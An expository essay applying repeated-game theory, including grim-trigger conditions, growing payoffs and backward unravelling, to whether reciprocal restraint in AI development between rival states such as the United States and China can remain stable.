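# Repeated games with growing stakes and the stability of reciprocal AI restraint

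## Reciprocal restraint as a repeated game

Under reciprocal AI restraint, each of two rival states holds its AI development below the speed it could reach alone, because the other does the same. The states may pause development, which stops it, or pace it, which slows it. No higher authority enforces the arrangement. Each state keeps to it because it would lose the other's restraint if it broke the agreement. The question is whether such a bargain survives as AI becomes more valuable. The United States and China have so far agreed on little binding restraint. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a forum for talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported an understanding on military AI whose workings neither government has explained.

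One way to answer the question is with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The standard analysis starts with a single choice and then repeats it.

### One round

Suppose that two states each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. Racing means developing AI capability at full speed. A state makes a breakout if it races, openly or in secret, while the other keeps to restraint. Suppose also that each state receives T = 5 from its own breakout, C = 3 from mutual restraint, R = 1 from mutual racing, and S = 0 from restraint while the rival races. The first number in each cell below is the payoff of the state that chooses the row.

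**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival restrains, racing pays 5 and restraint 3. If the rival races, racing pays 1 and restraint 0. Racing is the better choice either way, so both states race and get 1 each, although 3 each was available. Any game with the order T, C, R, S from best to worst is a prisoner's dilemma. (Textbooks usually write R for the reward of mutual cooperation and P for the punishment of mutual defection; C and R take those places here.)

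The rest of the analysis depends on two differences between the payoffs. Temptation, T minus C, is the immediate gain from breakout. The value of cooperation, C minus R, is what each side loses per period when restraint gives way to a race. With these numbers, both equal 2.

Researchers disagree about whether AI competition has this structure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose the view that a state should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, which would match the most competent humans in every cognitive field) before its rivals do. They represent that view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, where only the order of the numbers matters, and they dispute that order. They argue that a race raises the risk of losing control of AI and of preventive war, and that the first state to reach AGI may not be able to dominate the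 others. Racing might then make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but a state facing a restrained opponent would do better to show restraint too.

That describes a different game, the stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a deer, but one who runs after a hare gets a smaller, surer meal. Swapping the two highest payoffs in the first table, so that C = 5 and T = 3, gives a stag hunt.

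**Stag hunt**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is now each side's best outcome, so a state that trusts its rival has no reason to break out. If it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing too. Both mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. With the payoffs in the table, restraint is the better choice if a state believes there is at least a one in three chance that its rival will also restrain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence with the same structure, which it calls a "trust dilemma". In its account, informed and rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they believed that others will.

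The two camps disagree mainly about the size of T. Those who think the winner of the race will gain lasting dominance at a tolerable risk put T above C, while those who think the winner will probably end up in a war or with an AI it cannot control put T below C.

Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, but states can still fail at it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied both games to arms and gave reasons why a state might race even though mutual restraint is its first choice. It may doubt that the other side understands the situation, or fear that new leaders there will want something else, since no government can bind its successors. It may also overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would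 follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and favoured building, but did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

### Letting the round repeat

The prisoner's dilemma is the harder case for restraint, and repetition matters most there. States choose their AI policy repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the defence budgets of military rivals as an example of a conflict that a repeated game describes better than a single round. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the competition for superintelligence as a single round for simplicity, but says that a sequence of moves would be more realistic. A round might then stand for a budget year or the time it takes to train a new generation of models.

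When the round repeats, a state must weigh future payoffs against present ones. The discount factor, d, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to a payoff one period later compared with the same payoff now. At d = 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 today if it arrives next year and as 2.43 if it arrives the year after. The discount factor can also express the chance that the game continues. In an experiment on AI races, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the game ends after each round with probability 0.2 from the fifth round on, so the discount factor is 0.8 and a game lasts nine rounds on average. For two governments, both meanings apply together. If a state gives next year a weight of 0.9 and sees a 90% chance that the rivalry will continue in its present form, its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

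The players also need a rule for responding to each other. The simplest is the grim trigger, in which a player shows restraint until the other side breaks out, then races forever. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, introduced the general form of the argument, in which players respond to any breach by reverting permanently to the single-round equilibrium.

Suppose that both states follow the grim trigger, and that one of them considers a breakout. If it keeps to restraint, it receives C in this round and in every later one:

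C + dC + d²C + … = C / (1 − d)

If it breaks out, it receives T now and R in every round after that, because the rival races from then on and racing is the best reply:

T + dR + d²R + … = T + dR / (1 − d)

Restraint is worth keeping when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Taking C and the later R payments from both sides leaves

T − C ≤ d / (1 − d) × (C − R)

The left side is temptation, and the right side is the value of cooperation multiplied by the worth of all future rounds together relative to the present one. The multiplier is 1 at a discount factor d of 0.5, 4 at 0.8 and 9 at 0.9. When temptation and the value of cooperation both equal 2, the multiplier must be at least 1, so d must be at least 0.5. The online textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses the same four payoffs and checks the case d = 0.6, where the discounted average payoff per round is 3 for restraint and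 2.6 for breakout.

A threat supports restraint only if the other side believes it. Game theorists test this with subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten defined in 1975 as a set of strategies from which no side gains by departing at any point, including points the game would reach only after a breach. In such an equilibrium, each side would carry out its threats. The grim trigger, under which both sides race forever after a breakout, meets this test because racing is the best response to a rival who will always race. In other games, the harshest available punishment may also hurt the punisher, so Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, had to add penalties for players who failed to carry it out. The prisoner's dilemma needs no such penalties, because mutual racing already holds each side to the lowest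 payoff its rival can force on it.

The argument holds only if the game has no known last round. If both sides know when the game will end, racing in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The grim trigger sustains restraint at the lowest discount factor because it punishes a breakout permanently. Tit for tat, which copies the other side's move from the previous round, lets a state break out once, accept one round of S while the rival retaliates, and then return to mutual restraint. With the payoffs above, this is unattractive only if 5 + 0 does not exceed 3 + 3d, which requires a discount factor d of at least two thirds. A more forgiving rule copes better with misread signals but requires both states to be more patient.

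Both states have to pass the test, each with its own payoffs and discount factor. If one state has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4, their average of 0.65 is above the 0.5 threshold, but steady restraint still fails because the second state gains by breaking out and the first can foresee this. Haag and Lagunoff (2002) studied such unequal pairs in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*. In their two-player model, full cooperation requires both players to be above the threshold, and widening the gap in patience while holding the average constant generally lowers the amount of cooperation the pair can sustain. For two governments, this means the less patient one limits how much restraint they can sustain.

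### Restraint is possible, and so is racing

The condition above determines when one particular arrangement can last, while the folk theorem covers arrangements in general. If the players are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than it could secure against a hostile rival can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that for two players this holds even when every threat has to be credible. With the payoffs used here, each state can secure 1 by racing, so any achievable pair of averages above 1 qualifies. This includes mutual restraint, at 3 each, and very lopsided bargains in which one state averages a little over 4 and the other barely more than 1.

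Patterns other than steady restraint have their own thresholds. The two states could in principle take turns racing while the other holds back. With these payoffs, that arrangement can be sustained at a discount factor as low as 0.25, half of what steady restraint needs, but it gives each side only about 2.5 per round in the long run. Two governments seem unlikely to agree to it.

Mutual racing is also an equilibrium at any discount factor. If each state expects the other to race in every round whatever happens, its best reply is to do the same. Restraint is therefore not guaranteed even when states are patient enough to sustain it.

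*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) treats the repeated game as a single choice between two plans, which here are the grim trigger and racing throughout. With T = 5, C = 3, R = 1, S = 0 and a discount factor of 0.6, two states that both follow the grim trigger get a total of 7.5 each, and two that always race get 2.5 each. If one state follows the grim trigger and the other always races, the racer gets 6.5 and the other gets 1.5. Mutual restraint is now the best outcome for both, and racing is the better reply only to a racer, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms, who used slightly different payoffs, concluded that the problem of cooperation remained but had become a problem of trust. So even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are wrong about the single round, two patient states may still face the choice they describe.

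How much a state must trust its rival to choose the grim trigger depends on the discount factor. At 0.6, the state does better with the grim trigger only if it believes there is at least a one-in-two chance that its rival is following the same plan. At 0.8, a one-in-seven chance is enough.

Whether a state should trust its rival also depends on S, the payoff from restraint against a rival that races. S does not appear in the grim trigger condition, because a state considering breaking out compares only T, C and R. If S were −5 instead of 0, the threshold for steady restraint would still be 0.5. But at a discount factor of 0.8, a state would need a one-half chance that its rival is cooperative, up from one in seven, to justify restraint. Jervis considered the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma, the tendency of measures that make one state safer to make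 others less safe. In his example, the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about S, in the model's terms. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

### The assumption of constant stakes

All of these results assume that T, C, R and S are the same in every round. A single comparison was enough because the future looks the same from the hundredth round as from the first, so a state with no reason to break out today will never have one. *Repeated Games* mentions games whose payoffs change over time only as an extension of the standard theory. With AI, the payoffs are likely to change while the bargain is in force, and temptation and the value of cooperation may grow at different rates.

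## How growing payoffs change the condition for restraint

Suppose temptation grows by a factor a each period and the value of cooperation by a factor b, where a factor of 1.2 means 20% growth. If T, C and R are the payoffs at date 0, temptation at date t is (T − C)aᵗ and the value of cooperation is (C − R)bᵗ. Both states still follow the grim trigger and have the discount factor d.

A state that breaks out at date t gains (T − C)aᵗ at once and loses the value of cooperation in every later period. Seen from date t, those losses add up to

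(C − R)bᵗ × (db + (db)² + (db)³ + …)

Each term in the brackets is db times the one before, because the loss grows by b while discounting shrinks it by d. If db is below 1, the terms in the brackets add up to db / (1 − db). Restraint is worth keeping at date t when

(T − C) / (C − R) × (a/b)ᵗ ≤ db / (1 − db)

When a and b both equal 1, this is the condition for constant stakes. If payoffs grow, the left side depends on the date, so the condition has to hold at every date, not only at the start.

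The condition for restraint depends only on the differences between payoffs, so it does not change if AI becomes more valuable in a way that adds the same amount to T, C and R. This could happen, for example, through medical uses that would benefit both states with or without a race.

Experiments give some support to weighing payoffs and the future together in this way. Murnighan and Roth (1983) combined twelve payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma with three probabilities that the game would continue. The effect of the payoffs on how often people cooperated depended on the probability of continuing, and the equilibrium model predicted this better than the alternatives.

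### Equal growth

If temptation and the value of cooperation grow at the same rate, a/b is 1 and the condition no longer depends on the date. It is then the same as the condition for constant stakes, with db in place of d, so growth has the same effect as more patience. For example, a state with a discount factor of 0.45 falls below the threshold of 0.5 when stakes are constant, but 20% growth raises its effective factor to 0.54, which is above the threshold. If temptation and the value of cooperation instead shrink by 20% a period, a state needs a discount factor of at least 0.625.

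Economists know this result from the study of cartels. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, considered two firms that sell the same product and share the market at a high price. A firm that undercuts the other takes the whole profit for one period, and then a price war reduces profits to zero. Temptation and the value of cooperation are both half of the joint profit, so the threshold is 0.5, as in the example here. If demand grows at rate g, the threshold falls to 1 / (2(1 + g)), or about 0.42 at 20% growth. Capuano (2002) also found that demand growth, other things equal, lowers the discount factor that collusion requires.

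Courts and competition authorities have often taken the opposite view, that growth makes collusion harder. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that the views differ because their own calculation holds the number of firms fixed, while a growing market may attract new ones. Vasconcelos (2008), in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, showed that the threat of entry can undermine a cartel before any newcomer arrives. A price war delays entry by making the market less attractive, and this delay can make cheating worthwhile for the existing firms. In AI, the entrant would be a third state or a company that joins the race because the payoff has grown, a possibility that the two-state condition leaves out.

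Growth also lowers the trust that restraint requires. At a discount factor of 0.6 with constant stakes, a state needs a one-in-two chance that its rival is cooperative. If all the payoff differences grow by 20% a period, the required chance falls to about one in four. This assumes that R − S, the loss from showing restraint for a round while the rival races, grows no faster than the other differences. If R − S grows by 50% a period, two states that decide afresh at date 10 each need a chance of about three in four, even though the condition for restraint still holds.

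In some models, the players let stakes grow deliberately. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who are unsure of each other begin with low stakes and let them rise. Cooperation between trustworthy partners is viable however pessimistic they are at first. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) write in *Starting Small* that "as stakes rise the future becomes more important".

Growing stakes help cooperation only up to a point. In one experiment, pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma exactly twice, with a fixed total at stake. Joint earnings were highest when about a third of the stakes fell in the first round and two thirds in the second. When more of the stakes fell in the second round, cooperating in the first risked so little that it revealed little about a partner, and the temptation to defect grew in the second, when there was no later round to protect. Rivals in AI also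 have less control than these players did, since the stakes may rise whether or not they have built trust.

If db reaches 1, the sum of future losses from a breakout has no limit. At a discount factor of 0.9 and 20% growth, for example, db is 1.08, so each later loss has a larger present value than the one before it. If growth never stops, these losses outweigh any finite gain from a breakout, even one that is growing faster than the value of cooperation. For a breakout that gains ten times the current value of cooperation, the losses would exceed the gain within eight periods.

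Modellers usually exclude this case. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two AI firms whose profits rise exponentially with their own capability, at rate α, and fall with their rival's, at rate β. If both race side by side, their profits grow at rate α − β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms discount the future at a rate above α − β, which keeps total payoffs finite even if the race lasts forever. In the notation used here, this assumption means that db stays below 1.

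### Temptation that grows faster

Now suppose temptation and the value of cooperation both start at 2, but temptation grows by 50% a period (a = 1.5) and the value of cooperation by 20% (b = 1.2). With a discount factor of 0.6, the effective factor db is 0.72, so the right side of the condition is 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.57. The left side starts at 1 and grows by 25% each period.

| Date | Temptation | Discounted future loss | Is restraint worth keeping? |
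|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.4 | Yes |
| 3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 10.1 | 10.7 | Yes |
| 5 | 15.2 | 12.8 | No |

Over these five periods, what a state loses by breaking out more than doubles, but what it gains becomes more than seven times as large. The condition holds through date 4 and fails at date 5. Each row is calculated as if restraint would otherwise last forever, so if both states can foresee the failure at date 5, restraint may collapse sooner.

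The date when the condition fails depends heavily on the assumed values. If temptation grows by 30% instead of 50%, the condition holds through date 11. If temptation starts at half the value of cooperation, it holds through date 7. If the discount factor is 0.8 instead of 0.6, it holds through date 14. The condition still fails eventually in each case, because a ratio that keeps growing passes any fixed limit. Only an effective factor of 1 or more would prevent this, and that requires growth without end.

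If the value of cooperation grows faster than temptation, restraint becomes easier over time and can become possible even if it was not at first. For example, with a discount factor of 0.5 and 50% growth in the value of cooperation each period, the right side of the condition is 3. If temptation starts at five times the value of cooperation and grows by 20% each period, the left side falls from 5 at date 0 to 4, 3.2 and then 2.56 at date 3. Two states that begin by racing could therefore sustain restraint from date 3.

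Whether temptation or the value of cooperation grows faster depends on why AI is becoming more valuable. Capabilities that matter most when only one state has them raise T and therefore temptation. For example, RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other, then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from a breakthrough. But if more capable systems make a race more likely to end in an accident or a war, R falls and the value of cooperation rises. Both changes could happen at once, so evidence that AI has become more important does not by itself show whether the condition for restraint is becoming easier or harder to meet.

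### A contest that may end

The discount factor has so far covered both impatience and the chance that the rivalry continues. Let d now stand for impatience alone, and let q be the chance in each period that the contest ends decisively, for example because one state gains an irreversible lead. Restraint has no value after that point, so future losses count only if the contest continues. The effective discount factor becomes d(1 − q)b.

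With a discount factor of 0.9, 20% growth and equal starting values, restraint requires an effective factor of at least 0.5. It survives if q, the risk that the contest ends, is 0.5, which gives an effective factor of 0.54, but fails if q is 0.6, which gives 0.43. The highest q at which restraint survives is about 0.54, compared with about 0.44 if stakes are constant. Larger risks require much faster growth. At a q of 0.8, the stakes would have to grow almost threefold each period.

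The value of winning does not appear in this calculation. Ivaldi and colleagues show why with a model in which, with some probability each period, one of two firms makes an innovation that drives the other out of the market. Each firm is equally likely to innovate, whether or not it has cheated on the cartel. The expected prize therefore adds the same amount to the payoffs from colluding and from cheating, and cancels out. The chance of innovation still makes collusion harder, but only because it makes future cartel profits less likely. By the same logic, a growing prize for the winner does not weaken restraint as long as a breakout does not improve a state's chance of winning.

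With AI, a breakout would probably improve a player's chance of winning the final prize. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an unsafe choice moves a player 1.5 steps along the race and a safe one only 1 step, and the final prize is 100, compared with 4 per round. When the prize is that large, even a small effect on the odds can matter. At an effective factor of 0.54, with temptation and the value of cooperation both at 2, a player who breaks out gains 2 and loses 2.35 in future payoffs. If the breakout also adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a prize worth 100 today, the gain rises to 3 and restraint fails. When a breakout improves the odds of winning a growing prize, the prize is part of temptation, and its growth raises a.

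Racing may also change q itself. Kochov and Song (2020), in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, analysed games in which each player's discount factor depends on what the players do, although they were thinking of changes in patience. If mutual racing brings the end of the contest closer, the prospect of an early victory makes breakout more attractive to a state, while the prospect of a disaster that ruins both sides makes it less so.

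There is no agreement on whether a decisive end is likely. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) set out to distinguish temporary leads in AGI from self-reinforcing ones. One view is that rivals invest and imitate until an early advantage wears away, as happened with earlier general-purpose technologies, and that the only uncertainty is how long this takes. In that case q is close to zero, and growth helps restraint almost as much as in the case of equal growth. The other view, RAND notes, is that AGI could let a leader entrench its position permanently, which implies that q could be large.

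The chance of success in each round could also rise over time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, whose model stops when one side develops superintelligence, suggests this as a more realistic extension. The effective discount factor would then decline over time. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied discount factors that fall towards zero, for instance because the chance of another round is vanishing. For an important class of games, they identified exactly which sequences of discount factors still allow equilibria other than the trivial one, so the speed of the decline matters. In the two-choice game used here, with equal growth, restraint cannot survive once the effective factor has permanently fallen below 0.5.

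All these figures are rates per period, and a period is most naturally the time a state takes to notice a breakout and respond. Ivaldi and colleagues found that firms which can adjust their prices more often find collusion easier to sustain, because a firm that cheats profits for less time. An effective factor of 0.43 a year is too low to sustain restraint, but it corresponds to about 0.81 a quarter. If the states could respond every quarter, and the temptation to break out and the value of cooperation were still equal over a quarter, that would be well above the level restraint requires.

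### Growth that levels off

No payoff is likely to grow forever. Suppose that growth stops at date N and that payoffs stay constant from then on. The future no longer includes any growth, so the right side of the condition drops to d / (1 − d), while temptation stays at the level it has reached:

(T − C) / (C − R) × (a/b)ᴺ ≤ d / (1 − d)

If temptation has grown at least as fast as the value of cooperation, restraint is hardest for the two states to sustain once payoffs stop growing. At earlier dates, temptation was no larger relative to the value of cooperation, and the states could still expect payoffs to grow.

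When growth is equal, states lose the extra patience that growth gave them once it levels off. The state with a discount factor of 0.45, which passed the test with endless 20% growth, fails it when growth stops. A state with a discount factor of 0.6 passes either way. The future can also no longer outweigh any temptation, however large. At a discount factor of 0.9, all future rounds together are worth nine times the current value of cooperation once growth has ended, so a breakout that gains ten times that current value is now worth more than continued restraint.

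When temptation grows faster than the value of cooperation, restraint can still last if growth stops early enough. With a discount factor of 0.8, and temptation and the value of cooperation growing by 50% and 20% as before, restraint fails at date 15 if growth never stops. If growth stops at date 6 or earlier, restraint can last indefinitely. If it stops at date 7, restraint fails because temptation is then 4.8 times the value of cooperation, while future cooperation is worth only 4 times that value. Restraint would be harder to sustain through a temporary peak in stakes than on a plateau of the same height, because smaller payoffs follow the peak.

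Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which cooperation depends on the long-run discount factor. The factor starts close to 1 and declines towards 0.5 without reaching it. The same sequence of effective discount factors arises if two states have a discount factor of 0.5 and the stakes nearly double at first, then grow more and more slowly. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and defecting against a cooperator pays T. If T is 4, the temptation to defect (T − 2) equals the value of cooperation (2 − 0), so the threshold is exactly 0.5, and cooperation is possible when the decline is slow enough. If T is 5, the threshold is 0.6. The discount factor eventually falls below that, so cooperation is impossible from the first round, however slow the decline, even though the game never ends.

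Lee (2024) reached a bleaker conclusion about growth. In Lee's model, people can cooperate to enlarge a shared pie or compete for larger shares of it. The pie and the shares change only gradually, and nobody can take back a contribution to growth. Growth eventually stops, and the players then fight over shares forever, whatever their discount factor. Lee contrasts this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patient players could still cooperate. The difference matters for AI because chips, models and expertise also carry over from one period to the next. A breach changes how the rival behaves, as in a repeated game, but it may also leave one side permanently stronger, which the condition used here does not capture.

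### Growth rates that no one can observe

Nobody can measure a and b, so restraint depends on each government's estimates of them, which may be wrong and may differ from its rival's. Measuring the value of cooperation would require observing both mutual restraint and a race, and only one of the two can happen at a time. Temptation depends on a breakout that may never take place. Even the end of the contest might be hard to recognise. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. Another model of the race, from RAND, also relies on governments' perceptions, assuming that states decide by weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks.

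The formula therefore cannot predict when an agreement will fail. The agreement in the example above fails at date 5 if temptation grows by 50% and at date 12 if it grows by 30%, and no available evidence could settle which rate is closer to the truth. More detailed models have the same difficulty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how long two rivals could sustain an AI agreement, then varies its inputs one at a time, including the discount rate and how fast technology spreads. Compute growth and the cost of monitoring change the agreement's duration most, and both are easier to estimate than a government's private view of what a breakout would be worth.

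Restraint is worth keeping as long as the temptation to defect at each date is no larger than the discounted value of all the cooperation that would follow, whether or not payoffs grow steadily. If temptation and the value of cooperation grow in proportion and the game continues, growth at any rate makes this condition easier to meet, so rising stakes alone do not erode restraint. If temptation persistently outgrows the value of cooperation, and the effective discount factor stays below 1 by some margin, restraint eventually fails whatever the starting payoffs. In both cases, a higher chance of a decisive end to the contest weakens restraint, unless racing itself changes how or when the contest ends.

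The states do not need to know the exact discount factor either. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) examines strategies that remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. The grim trigger is one such strategy in a prisoner's dilemma with constant or proportionally growing stakes. Two governments could disagree about whether their effective factor is 0.7 or 0.9 and still both find restraint worthwhile, since both figures are above 0.5. A disagreement about whether temptation is growing faster than the value of cooperation is more serious. A government that believes its rival's temptation is outgrowing that value will expect the rival to break out eventually, even if the rival sees no reason to.

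## When an expected breakdown undoes restraint today

In the example where temptation grows by 50% a period and the value of cooperation by 20%, restraint fails from date 5 on. The calculation shows restraint as worth keeping before then only because each row includes the benefits of cooperation that lasts forever. Two states that foresee the failure have to exclude the benefits from date 5 on, and this can make restraint fail earlier too. Game theorists use the term "unravelling" for this process, in which cooperation collapses backward from a future date at which everyone expects it to fail.

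### Working backward from date 5

The table compares temptation with the discounted future loss from a breakout. One column shows the loss if restraint would otherwise last forever, and the last column shows the loss if it would otherwise last only through date 4.

| Date | Temptation | Loss if restraint would last forever | Loss if restraint would last through date 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
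| 1 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 0 |

At date 4, each state knows that both will race from date 5 whatever happens now. A breakout gains 10.1 and forfeits nothing, so both race. The 2.5 that a breakout at date 3 would have forfeited was the discounted value of restraint at date 4. Without that restraint, a breakout at date 3 forfeits nothing either, and both race then too. The same reasoning applies at date 2. At dates 1 and 0, the loss in the last column is larger than temptation, so two states that could count on restraint through date 4 would keep to it. But each knows that the other will race at dates 2, 3 and 4, so both race from the start, and each gives up five rounds of restraint worth 5.8 at date 0.

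Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, set out the same argument for a game with a known number of rounds. The rivalry in the AI example has no last round, but restraint still unravels because there is a last date at which it could hold. This is also why cooperation was impossible from the first round in Benoît and Krishna's endless game with a falling discount factor.

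The argument also assumes that from date 5 on, a state that breaks out gains no more than the other loses, so that T − C is no larger than C − S. Without this assumption, the states might replace steady restraint from date 5 on by taking turns, with one racing while the other holds back, and the prospect of those turns would give them something to lose. Under the assumption, the two states together never do better than under mutual restraint. A state that holds back while its rival races loses R − S, which by date 9 is more than six times the current value of cooperation. All the future gains of both states together are worth only about five times that value, so no promise of later turns could make up for the loss. Both states therefore race from date 9 on, and the backward argument applies from there to date 0.

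The assumption is plausible if AI mainly gives one state power over the other, since one side's gain is the other's loss. It is less plausible if a breakout mostly produces wealth that does the rival little harm. Kreps and colleagues impose the same condition on their payoffs and note that without it both players would do better by taking turns defecting than by cooperating in every round.

### How certain the breakdown has to be

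Governments will not know when restraint will fail, but this uncertainty alone does not stop an expected breakdown from undoing restraint today. If temptation grows by 30% instead of 50%, restraint fails from date 12 instead of date 5. Two governments that are unsure which rate is right still know that restraint will have failed by date 12, and they can reason backward from that date as well as from date 5.

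Restraint can hold today if there is a large enough chance that it will never fail. Suppose both governments expect to learn at date 1 whether temptation will keep outgrowing the value of cooperation. If it will, both race from then on. If it will not, temptation and the value of cooperation both grow by 20% a period, and restraint can last. Restraint at date 0 is worth keeping if the chance of the second outcome is at least 39%, because 39% of the loss of 5.1 equals the temptation of 2. If the governments will not find out until date 4, the chance must be at least 76%, because temptation reaches 6.8 by date 3.

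Small doubts about the number of rounds can matter more than these figures suggest. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is just short of common knowledge. (A fact is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.) The result concerns Nash equilibrium, which, unlike subgame-perfect equilibrium, allows threats that a player would not want to carry out. It is therefore weaker support for an agreement between two governments.

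People in experiments do not follow the backward argument closely either. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the payoffs and the number of rounds had a significant effect on how much people cooperated at first. Players who reasoned backward would defect from the first round regardless of either. Embrey and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on whether cooperation declines with experience as inconclusive.

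### Leaving something to lose

Restraint unravels because both states will race from date 5 whatever they did before. If their later conduct could depend on what they did earlier, a breakout at date 4 would again carry a penalty. Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that later play can depend on earlier play in this way even when the last round is known, as long as a single round has several equilibria and each player does better in one of them than in another. The players can promise the better equilibrium in the final rounds as a reward for cooperating earlier, and threaten the worse one as a punishment. Both are credible because each calls for playing an equilibrium of the single round. If the game is long enough, the players can sustain almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless game.

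For example, suppose two states with a discount factor of 0.6 play several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and then one round of the stag hunt in which mutual restraint gives each state 5 and mutual racing gives each 1. A state that breaks out in the last prisoner's dilemma round gains 2 immediately. If its breakout leads to racing in the stag hunt, it loses 4 one round later, or 2.4 after discounting. Restraint therefore holds in that round and in every earlier one, where a state would lose even more by breaking out.

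A prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the theorem cannot support restraint in the AI example as it stands. It could do so if the dangers of a race grew so large that, from some date on, each state preferred mutual restraint to its own breakout. If only one state had that preference, the other would still race whatever its rival chose, and mutual racing would remain the only equilibrium.

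*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) weakened the requirement by showing that it can be enough for one player to have two equilibrium payoffs at first. The threat of the worse payoff makes that player willing to reward or punish the other, which gives the other player something to lose as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player starts with a second equilibrium payoff.

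States could also create a second equilibrium by agreement. Benoît and Krishna describe two players who each pay into a joint bank account before a long prisoner's dilemma. At the end the account holds 8, and each player announces how to divide it. They receive those amounts if their announcements match and nothing otherwise. An equal split is an equilibrium, and so is giving everything to one player. A player who defects in the last round gains 3 but risks losing 4, because the other player can then be given the whole account. The possible loss only has to exceed the gain from defecting in the last round, so the deposit can be small compared with the payoffs of the whole game.

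Such a deposit has to be large when stakes grow. To hold restraint through date 4 in the AI example, each state would need to risk at least 16.9 at date 5, which after discounting equals the temptation of 10.1 at date 4. Holding restraint through date 5 would require 25.3 at date 6, and the figure rises by half with each further date. The scheme also needs a bank that neither state controls.

### Restraint by degrees

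So far each state has chosen only between racing and restraint. Bernheim and Dasgupta found that allowing intermediate levels can prevent unravelling even when the discount factor falls towards zero. But if the players have a finite number of choices and a single round has one equilibrium, every departure from that equilibrium gives someone a gain from cheating that is never smaller than some fixed minimum. Eventually the future is worth less than this minimum, and cooperation unravels from there.

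If players can cooperate by any amount, however small, the gain from cheating has no minimum. A state racing at the speed that suits it best loses almost nothing by going slightly slower, because its payoff is nearly flat around its best choice. Halving that small slowdown cuts the state's loss to about a quarter, while its rival still gets about half the benefit. The gain from cheating therefore shrinks faster than the benefit of restraint, which makes smaller amounts of restraint easier to sustain.

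To see why the speed of the decline matters, let e be the degree of restraint. The gain from cheating at date t is roughly proportional to the square of e at that date, and the benefit of continuing is roughly proportional to e at the next date, multiplied by the discount factor. When the discount factor falls, the next round has to contain enough restraint to make up for it. If the factor falls too fast, the required restraint soon exceeds any possible level. Bernheim and Dasgupta found that cooperation is possible only if this sum stays finite, where dₜ is the discount factor at date t:

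(ln d₁)/2 + (ln d₂)/4 + (ln d₃)/8 + …

A discount factor that halves every round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) meets this condition, even though the future soon becomes almost worthless, but one that squares every round (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on) does not.

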